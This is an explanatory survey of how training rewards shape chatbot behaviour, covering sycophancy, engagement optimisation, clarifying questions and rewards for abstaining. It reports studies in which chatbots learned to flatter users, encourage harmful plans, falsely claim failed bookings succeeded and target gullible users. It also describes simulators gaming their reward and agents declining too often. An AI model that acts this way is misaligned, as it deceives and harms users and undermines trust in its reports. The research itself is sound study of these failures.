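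Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the comparisons so that agreement is not rewarded when the user needs correction. They also show that replacing human raters with an automated judge can introduce the same problem. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

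The researchers then used GRPO to train copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric and 36.9% for rubrics that favored the opposite values. The difference between the two sets of rubrics grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 points at the end. Twenty randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions, so the experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage sycophancy, but not that most do.

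### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and explains the training and the decision to release the update in more detail.

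OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included fresher data, changes to how the model used memories of earlier chats, and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before release, automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it.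 It launched the update because users had reacted well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give more thumbs-up ratings to agreeable responses, a more agreeable model can score better both during training and in the test meant to check that training.

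The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could report directly what it had changed, how the tests had turned out and why it had launched the update, but its explanation of the cause was more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may together have contributed to the sycophancy. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift larger. Memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

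This explanation is plausible because, when a chatbot's reward is the sum of several signals, a new signal can outweigh an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. For example, a flattering response that loses 0.2 points on the primary signal but gains 0.3 from predicted thumbs-up ratings now gets a higher total reward. However, neither account gives the weights or the results of training the same model without the thumbs signal, so they do not show how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

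After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early. In training, it said it would change how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

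### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied the effects of training on user ratings in a controlled setting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. They used KTO, a method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs ratings better than a method that needs comparisons between responses. After each round, the updated chatbot talked to more simulated users and trained on their ratings.

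The simulations covered four situations, and in each the chatbot found a harmful way to raise its ratings:

| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| Users tell a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Encourage them |
| Users try to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
| Users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
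| Users reveal a political opinion in a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. At first, every simulated user rated them highly, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rating harmful encouragement highly. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. According to Williams and colleagues, it also learned to target such users when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

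The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy experiment, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each training round often helped. But in the booking experiment, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking at all, which the filter caught less reliably. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the harmful chatbot scored about the same on these tests as the original.

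The study used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them reward bad advice. The results therefore don't indicate how often a deployed chatbot would learn to manipulate people, but they do show that a chatbot can learn to treat users differently according to how they rate it, and that average test scores can hide this.

Information about a user can also make current models agree with that user more, even when no one is training them on that person's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before a message from that user. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

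### Rewards for engagement

A company may also want its chatbot to keep people talking. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that a customer might want a model that maximizes time on its platform, which is not necessarily what users want. Meta openly pursued engagement with its AI characters. In A/B tests, Nie and colleagues measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them if they used them at all (depth). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

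The reward for reinforcement learning came mainly from people's choices of the more engaging response. The twelfth version, the exception among the eight, was optimized too far for this reward. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its responses above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and breadth hardly changed. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team then set a limit of 65% on how often the reward model should score a new version higher, and treated a large gap between the results on the two sets of prompts as a warning. The next three versions increased engagement again.

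Both measures track how much people use a character, which could rise because the character is helpful or because it is hard to stop using. The versions before launch also lost some of the original model's other abilities. The seventh version solved 50.5% of the problems on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as whether they would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. These predictions agreed well with the main reward model in a small study, but the team decided against using them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes are common, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to score flattery highly. The predictors could also score a response highly because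 of the type of conversation or the user's mood in earlier turns. The team used two of the predictors, and only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate.

Thumbs ratings also came too late to reward good clarifying questions. Users often gave no rating when a character asked what they meant, then gave a thumbs-up to the answer that followed. The predictor therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions, even when a question had made the answer possible. A reward has to account for what happens later in the conversation to give the question credit.

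## Rewards for the whole conversation: CollabLLM

Like thumbs ratings, any reward that scores one reply at a time tends to undervalue clarifying questions and favor an immediate answer, even one that misreads the request.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored each reply by how the conversation went afterwards. During training, a second language model played the user and continued the conversation. Li and colleagues had also counted later turns towards a reward, but their hand-written reward terms did not measure whether anyone got what they wanted.

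### Looking ahead

The reward for a reply is the average of R over several simulated continuations, where

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference. For code, it measures whether the program passes its tests; for math, whether the answer is correct; and for documents, how closely the wording matches a target article. The token cost grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. For code and math, λ was 0.0005, so every 200 tokens added 0.1 to the cost, up to a limit of 1 at 2,000 tokens. Interactivity is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant is and how well it understands the user's needs.

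Simulating every conversation to its end would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers simulated three continuations, each two turns long, and averaged their rewards. GPT-4o-mini played the user. The researchers gave it the user's goal, such as the target article, and instructed it to make vague requests at first, avoid detail and occasionally make mistakes.

In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a Python library. One reply immediately supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another reply asked which splitting method to use and how to handle errors. A judge that rated the helpfulness of the next reply preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second contained none. With two turns of lookahead, the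 second reply scored much higher, and that conversation ended with code that passed every test.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

| | Code at once | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that end in working code | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Task success | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Token cost | −0.80 (1,600 tokens) | −0.60 (1,200 tokens) |
| Interactivity | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Reward | 0.03 | 0.87 |

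Interactivity accounts for 0.30 points of the difference. A question that did not help with the task could therefore still receive the larger reward if the judge gave it a high interactivity rating.

The team used these rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B with several methods. The version in the next table was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies and needs no separate reward model.

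### Results with simulated and real users

| | Original model | Original model told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with target (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: passes tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity: documents / code / math (0–100) | 46 / 22 / 44 | 62 / 34 / 46 | 92 / 52 / 60 |
| Thousands of tokens: documents / code / math | 2.5 / 1.6 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 1.5 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 1.3 / 2.4 |

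Wu and colleagues summarize the gain in task performance as 18.5%, but this is relative to the prompted model, and the absolute gains were about 2 to 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, but the judge's instructions reserved the top rating for assistants that ask all relevant questions, so this measured nearly the same behavior that training had rewarded. On the document task, rewards without lookahead gave worse results even when they included all the same terms.

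CollabLLM also asked for clarification more often in a test unlike its training. After training only on coding conversations, it answered questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also did so on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

The strongest evidence comes from 201 paid participants, who each wrote a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised average satisfaction by 17.6% over the original model and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Of its users, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original. People took longer with the model that had only been told to ask questions than with the original, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over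 and over". CollabLLM also sometimes asked people to repeat what they had already told it, though the problem was milder. The study covered only writing, so it did not test whether the gains in code and math would carry over to real users.

### Naming what is missing: Abstain-R1

A designer can also skip simulating the rest of the conversation and reward a model for recognizing that information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines x and then asks for x² + y. In a good response, the model says it cannot answer because the problem never defines y. A response that abstains but gives a different reason is less useful.

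Their reward separates these cases. It also includes a point for correct formatting, which the table leaves out.

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. The best choice for the model in training depends on p, the chance that the question is answerable. If it would answer half of the answerable questions correctly, answering earns an average reward of 0.5p. Abstaining with the right explanation earns (1 − p) − p on average, which is more than answering when p is below 40%. With a wrong explanation, abstaining earns 0.3 × (1 − p) − p, which is more than answering only when p is below 17%. The reward therefore favors abstaining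 over a wider range of p when the model can explain what is missing.

However, if a question is certainly answerable, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. The reward trains the model to notice when a question is missing information, but discourages it from admitting when it doesn't know the answer.

Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate about 4,600 examples, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The table shows results on their own test of about 2,900 questions.

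| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains and explains correctly | Abstains on answerable | Answers answerable correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Imitation only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No reward for explanations | 64.5% | 50.2% | 17.2% | 55.9% |
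| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 8.5% | 78.6% |

Abstain-R1 identified missing information more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The reward for explanations helped only slightly. With it, 81% of the model's abstentions on unanswerable questions had a correct explanation, compared with 78% without it. The imitation stage mattered more. When the researchers skipped it, the model still learned to abstain on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% of them correctly.

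Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions, and accuracy did rise compared with the original model. But the same training without unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 67.5%, about 10 points higher than Abstain-R1's, so learning to abstain substantially reduced the gain.

### Pausing and then solving: GRIL

Abstain-R1's training ends when the model names the gap. GRIL, a method that Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, developed, goes on to supply the missing fact and rewards the model for using it. The researchers removed a sentence containing a number from each of many math problems and mixed these with an equal number of complete ones. For an incomplete problem, the reward was

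0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × (1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if not)

where n is the number of turns the model used before saying that it had insufficient information. In the earlier problem about Maria's apples, a model that pauses immediately, learns that Maria started with eight and answers "five" earns 1 point. If it guesses first and pauses on its second turn, it earns 0.85.

Pausing early is risky because, on a complete problem, a correct answer earns 1 point and an unnecessary pause lowers the reward by 2 points. If the model can recover from a wrong guess by pausing on the next turn, pausing first gains only 0.15 points on an incomplete problem, so it is worthwhile only when the model is at least 93% sure that something is missing.

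The trained models paused selectively. When half the problems were incomplete, Qwen2.5-3B detected 89% of the incomplete ones, and 98% of its pauses were justified. The next table shows how often three models eventually solved incomplete problems adapted from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Original | Told that information may be missing | Imitation training | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
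| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 72.8% |

The weakest model improved greatly, but a one-line warning produced much of the improvement for the other two. GRIL also raised accuracy on complete GSM8K problems, from 77.1% to 83.7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

GRIL's simulated user is unusually convenient because it knows whether the problem is incomplete and supplies exactly the missing sentence. When Qiu and colleagues mixed irrelevant chat into the reply, the success rate of the GRIL-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 61.6% to 47.2%. The reward also does not depend on how well the model phrases its request.

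### Scoring the question itself

Other designs reward the question directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) bases the reward on how much the exchange raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer. If the probability rises from 20% to 60%, the reward is log(0.6 / 0.2), or 1.10 before scaling. A question that yields nothing useful earns zero.

This approach requires a known correct answer. Rewarding any change in what the assistant is likely to do next avoids that requirement, but *InfoPO* (2026) warns that a model could then earn rewards by repeatedly asking "Could you tell me more?", because a long reply changes its next step even if it contains nothing relevant. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) combines four equally weighted scores for whether questions request information missing from the report, differ from one another, are ones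 the user can answer, and concern details that matter to the task. A generic question may do well on one score but will usually lose points on another.

### How simulated users differ from people

Language models that play users tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The simulators gave too much information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake. They also rated the assistant more favorably than people did.

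Such differences can make an assistant look much better than it is. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), an assistant based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users and 82% to 84% with three leading models playing the user. The error may also vary between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

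In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same reward and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, with instructions similar to CollabLLM's. Another was the same model trained to imitate users' messages from real chatbot conversations. They then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

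| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator (0–100) | Score with imitation-trained simulator (0–100) | People's preference over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with imitation-trained simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no more than the original. A gain in simulation shows only that an assistant does better with a particular kind of simulated user, as judged by a particular scorer, and people may not notice an improvement.

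This result does not overturn the CollabLLM study, in which training with a role-playing simulator produced an assistant that people preferred. CollabLLM used a larger model, and its reward included checked task success and a penalty for length, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on language-model judges. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

In an automatic comparison on real users' requests, replacing the role-playing model with a more capable one brought no significant gain. But enlarging the imitation-trained simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it over the original from 68% to 75%.

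### When the simulator games its reward

Simulators that imitate real users sound more natural but often forget what they are supposed to want. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, used reinforcement learning to correct this. Their reward was

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator mentions, and termination rewards it for ending the conversation only after mentioning them all. For naturalness, a second network, the detector, tries to distinguish simulated users from real ones, and the simulator earns a point if the detector rates it as more likely to be real.

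With a fixed detector, the simulator learned to maximize the naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations. The researchers therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. The share of conversations that fooled at least one of three separate detectors was 71.8% with the retrained detector, 42.0% with no naturalness reward and 11.3% with the fixed detector. Using a language model to judge naturalness was also worse than having no naturalness reward.

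Even the retrained detector did not clearly make the simulator more natural. Before reinforcement learning, the simulator already fooled at least one detector 68.2% of the time. A detector trained to recognize the simulator's output gave its conversations an average 25% chance of being real before reinforcement learning and 9% afterwards. The simulator improved more clearly at following the task. The share of conversations that were both natural enough and faithful to the user's goal rose from 27.8% to 46.2%, compared with 80.2% for real conversations. The imitation-trained simulator from Suh and colleagues' experiment scored only 14.1% on this measure, so a simulator can be far from realistic and still help to train a better assistant.

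Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had a judge compare each simulated message with the real user's. The judge scored each pair from 1 (the real message seemed more likely to be human) to 7 (the simulated one did). In early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that seemed "more human" to the judge than the real user's, so the researchers gave no extra reward for scores above 5. In a separate test, human judges mistook the simulator's chat messages for the real user's 57% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

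Phan and colleagues then trained assistants with their simulator, which they had rewarded for 13 realistic behaviors, including changing requirements midway and failing to answer clarifying questions. These assistants averaged 29.5 points across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with each of nine simulators not used to train either group. The researchers did not test the assistants with people. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, people did not prefer the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, even though it had also improved by 12 points with a simulator not used in its training.

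## A reward for declining to answer: the knowledge-graph system of Godin and colleagues

Abstain-R1's reward takes away a point for "I don't know" whenever a question has an answer, even if the model could only guess. An older system, described in *Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019), had a reward that favored declining over a wrong answer. The paper addresses question answering for assistants such as Alexa, which give one answer instead of a page of results. Researchers usually scored such systems with measures from web search, such as how often the right answer was among the top ten, and these measures give no credit for declining.

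### Answering by walking through facts

The system finds answers in a knowledge graph, a network whose points are entities (people, places, films) and whose labeled links are facts about them. A question consists of a starting entity and a relation, such as France and "capital of". The graph lacks the direct link between France and Paris, so the system has to infer the answer by another route. It might go from France to its president, Macron, and then to Paris, where he lives. Such a route can lead to a wrong answer, since a president may live outside the capital.

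The trained program, or agent, takes three steps, following a link or staying where it is at each one. Its answer is the entity where it ends up. FB15k-237, a public test graph with 14,505 entities and 272,115 facts, has about 20 links per entity, so a typical starting point has thousands of possible walks.

Godin and colleagues built on MINERVA, an agent that Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer*. MINERVA received a reward of 1 for ending at the right entity and 0 otherwise. In training, it tried 20 walks per question and learned by policy gradient, with a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so MINERVA always answered. For example, when asked who wrote the story behind the film *Sherlock Holmes*, it followed a link to one of the film's crew roles and answered "Wardrobe Supervisor".

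### The "no answer" node

Godin and colleagues linked every entity to an extra node called "no answer". On the *Sherlock Holmes* question, their agent also walked to "Wardrobe Supervisor", but then moved to "no answer" instead of stopping there.

Godin and colleagues first considered giving "no answer" the same reward as a correct answer when the graph contained no answer. They report that an agent with equal rewards learns to decline every time, because unanswerable questions have no common pattern for it to learn. Equal rewards also make the break-even confidence 100%, and declining is easy to learn because the agent can reach "no answer" in one step from anywhere in the graph.

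For 15.6% of the questions in Amazon's own data, no walk of the permitted length led to the answer. Restricting the point for declining to those questions would not have helped much, because an agent that always declined would have earned it almost as often as the ordinary agent found a correct answer (16.8%).

The researchers therefore set the reward at 10 for a correct answer, 0 for "no answer" and −0.1 for a wrong answer. They chose these numbers by trying several combinations on validation data. Because declining earned 0 on every question, they did not need labels showing which questions were unanswerable.

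### Far fewer errors, slightly fewer correct answers

The table shows results on FB15k-237 and on Alexa69k-378, a sample of Amazon's private graph. "Pretrained" agents imitated successful walks before reinforcement learning.

| Graph and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Precision | QA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237: rewards 1 and 0 | 24.8% | 75.3% | 0% | 24.8% | 39.7% |
| FB15k-237: rewards 1 and 0, pretrained | 27.4% | 72.6% | 0% | 27.4% | 43.0% |
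| FB15k-237: three-valued | 23.5% | 35.0% | 41.5% | 40.1% | 47.6% |
| FB15k-237: three-valued, pretrained | 27.4% | 29.3% | 43.4% | 48.4% | 52.2% |
| Alexa: rewards 1 and 0 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0% | 16.8% | 28.7% |
| Alexa: rewards 1 and 0, pretrained | 19.4% | 80.6% | 0% | 19.4% | 32.5% |
| Alexa: three-valued | 15.6% | 24.6% | 59.8% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| Alexa: three-valued, pretrained | 18.7% | 35.4% | 46.0% | 34.5% | 42.1% |

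On FB15k-237, the three-valued reward raised precision from 24.75% to 40.11% and lowered the answer rate from 100% to 58%. Correct answers fell by only 1.3 points, from 24.75% to 23.45% of all questions, although the agent declined 41.5% of them. This suggests that the ordinary agent would have been right on about 3% of the declined questions. The estimate is rough because the researchers trained the two agents separately, and the agents may also differ on the questions that both answered.

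An earlier workshop paper, *Using Ternary Rewards to Reason over Knowledge Graphs with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports a similar result on WN18RR, a graph of relations between words. Precision rose from 35% to 61%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell by only half a percentage point.

### The QA score and pretraining

Godin and colleagues combined precision and answer rate in a single number, their harmonic mean:

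QA score = 2 × precision × answer rate / (precision + answer rate)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. A system that answered 1% of the questions, all correctly, would score only 2%.

The QA score has its own break-even confidence, although its formula contains no explicit penalty for a wrong answer. For a system with precision P and answer rate A, answering one more question raises the score if the chance of being right is above P × (1 − P / A). For the three-valued agent on FB15k-237 without pretraining, this threshold is about 13%. An extra answer can therefore raise the score even when it is much more likely to be wrong than right.

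For pretraining, Godin and colleagues collected up to 100 walks between each question's starting entity and its answer. They used depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before trying another, because breadth-first search favors short walks. The network learned to imitate these walks, or to choose "no answer" if the search found none.

Pretraining increased correct answers and reduced wrong ones on FB15k-237. On the Alexa data, it raised correct answers by 3 points but wrong answers by almost 11. The QA score rose from 39.6% to 42.1%, while the net score fell from −9 to −17. Whether pretraining helped there depends on how much a wrong answer from Alexa harms the user.

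A system that never declines can also get a higher QA score than one that does. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*, Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018) improved MINERVA's training without letting it abstain. Their agent answered 32.9% of the FB15k-237 questions correctly, for a QA score of 49.5%. The three-valued agent scored lower than this until Godin and colleagues added pretraining.

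### Comparing the agent with the break-even formula

With rewards of 10 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −0.1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the chance of being correct exceeds 0.1 / 10.1, or about 1%. The best policy would therefore answer almost every question, but the agent declined more than 40% of them, including many that were apparently worth a guess.

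As a result, the three-valued agent scored lower on its own reward than an agent that never declined. Under that reward, the ordinary agent's results on FB15k-237 would score 10 × 0.2475 − 0.1 × 0.7525, or 2.40 points per question, while the three-valued agent scored 2.31. On the Alexa data, the ordinary agent would score 1.59, and the three-valued agent scored 1.54.

Godin and colleagues also varied the reward for a correct answer on FB15k-237, keeping the other two values fixed. The break-even column in the next table shows the formula's results for their settings.

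| Reward for a correct answer | Break-even confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 13.8% | Almost no questions answered |
| 1.25 | 7.4% | About 20% answered, half of them correctly |
| 5 | 2.0% | QA score close to its highest |
| 10 | 1.0% | 58% answered, 40% of them correctly |

The agent answered more as the break-even confidence fell, as the formula predicts, but it was far too cautious at every setting. The clearest case is the top row, where the reward was 0.625 and the trained agent answered almost nothing. An agent that answers nothing earns 0. Under the same reward, the ordinary agent's results would have earned 0.08 points per question, and those of the agent trained with a reward of 10 would have earned 0.11.

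When the researchers instead fixed the reward for a correct answer at 10 and varied the penalty, the QA score was highest for penalties between 0.1 and 0.25 and stayed high for every penalty they tried up to 0.5. These penalties all correspond to break-even confidences below 5%, so the formula predicts only modest changes.

### Why it declined so often

Unreachable answers explain little of the gap on FB15k-237. *AdaProp* (2022) found that the shortest route from question to answer was at most three steps long for 99.2% of test questions. The figure may be somewhat lower for Godin and colleagues' agent, because systems of this kind often leave out some links of heavily connected entities to save memory. On the Alexa data, unreachable answers could account for at most about a quarter of the declined questions.

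Many questions also have several good answers, only one of which counts. Das and colleagues classed 54% of FB15k-237's validation questions as one-to-many, such as who plays a given instrument. If 13 musicians fit equally well, the chance of naming the expected one is below 8%. That would justify declining at a reward of 0.625 but not at 10. It also can't explain why the agent declined nearly everything at 0.625, since other questions are much easier. In Lin and colleagues' tests, questions with a single answer had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.72, compared with 0.28 for questions with several. (This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the system's ranking, so 1 is perfect.)

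The agent's lack of skill early in training most likely explains the near silence. It doesn't yet know which walks lead to answers, so it is right far less often than it could be after more training. Suppose only 2% of its early answers are correct. With a reward of 10, answering earns 0.10 points on average, which is better than declining. With a reward of 0.625, answering loses 0.09 points on average, so training makes "no answer" more likely. The agent then makes fewer of the attempts from which it could have learned to find answers. The break-even formula uses the agent's current chance of being right, and training may settle on declining before that chance has had time to improve.

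Other work on graph walking supports the first part of this account. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain in *M-Walk* that policy-gradient methods need many attempts to find successful walks, particularly early in training. In the 2% example, all 20 walks would fail for about two questions in three. M-Walk planned ahead with a tree search, so it found more successful walks. It solved a puzzle about pouring milk between three containers 99% of the time, compared with 49% for an ordinary policy-gradient method. Lin and colleagues randomly blocked some links during training to make their agent try more varied walks. Without this step, its mean reciprocal rank on FB15k-237 fell from 0.38 to 0.31. However, neither group's agent could decline to answer, so these experiments do not show that early failure leads to too much abstention.

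Pretraining offers a partial test, because it gives the agent some skill before the rewards begin. If early failure were the whole explanation, pretrained agents should decline less. With pretraining, the answer rate rose from 40% to 54% on the Alexa data but fell slightly, from 58% to 57%, on FB15k-237. Pretraining also taught the agent to choose "no answer" when the search found no walk, which complicates the comparison.

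Incomplete graphs may also have made the agent more cautious. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a true answer and earn nothing because the graph lacks the fact that would confirm it. Under the three-valued reward, the agent would lose 0.1 points, as it would for a wrong answer.

Two choices outside the reward could also have increased abstention. Godin and colleagues kept the version of each agent with the highest QA score on validation data, and that score's break-even confidence was much higher than 1%. At test time, they took each agent's output from the single most probable walk it found. An agent that gave "no answer" a probability of 10% and spread the other 90% evenly over 20 walks would decline every time, because each of those walks would have a probability of 4.5%. The paper does not separate these effects from those of training.

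### What carries over to language models

The three-valued reward does not depend on a graph, and researchers later used the same three outcomes to train language models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. They tested Granite-3.3-2B, a small model from IBM, on about 100 multiple-choice medical questions.

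| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Granite could already answer nearly half of the questions before this training, and it switched to declining most of them when the break-even confidence exceeded that fraction. The formula predicted Granite's behavior much better than the graph agent's, probably because Granite did not have to learn the subject and the value of abstaining at the same time. A language model can still end up refusing every question, and later theory describes when this happens.

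Language models can also have the opposite problem and almost never decline to answer. The graph agent had a link to "no answer" at every step, so even random walks would often try it, but Granite wrote "I don't know" on only 0.03% of open-ended math problems, despite instructions to do so unless it was certain. Reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25 left its abstention rate at zero. Jha and colleagues then tried training it first to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", followed by reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5. It abstained on 39% of the problems, while wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and correct ones from 46% to 35%.

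Godin and colleagues' reward sizes may not have the same effect in GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so a reward of 10 has the same effect as one of 0.625 when the group contains only correct and wrong answers.

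## Rewards for correct answers only: why models learn to guess

MINERVA had no way to decline a question. A language model can always write "I don't know", but the usual automatic check scores that response zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this kind of scoring helps explain why chatbots still invent facts. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, meaning the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

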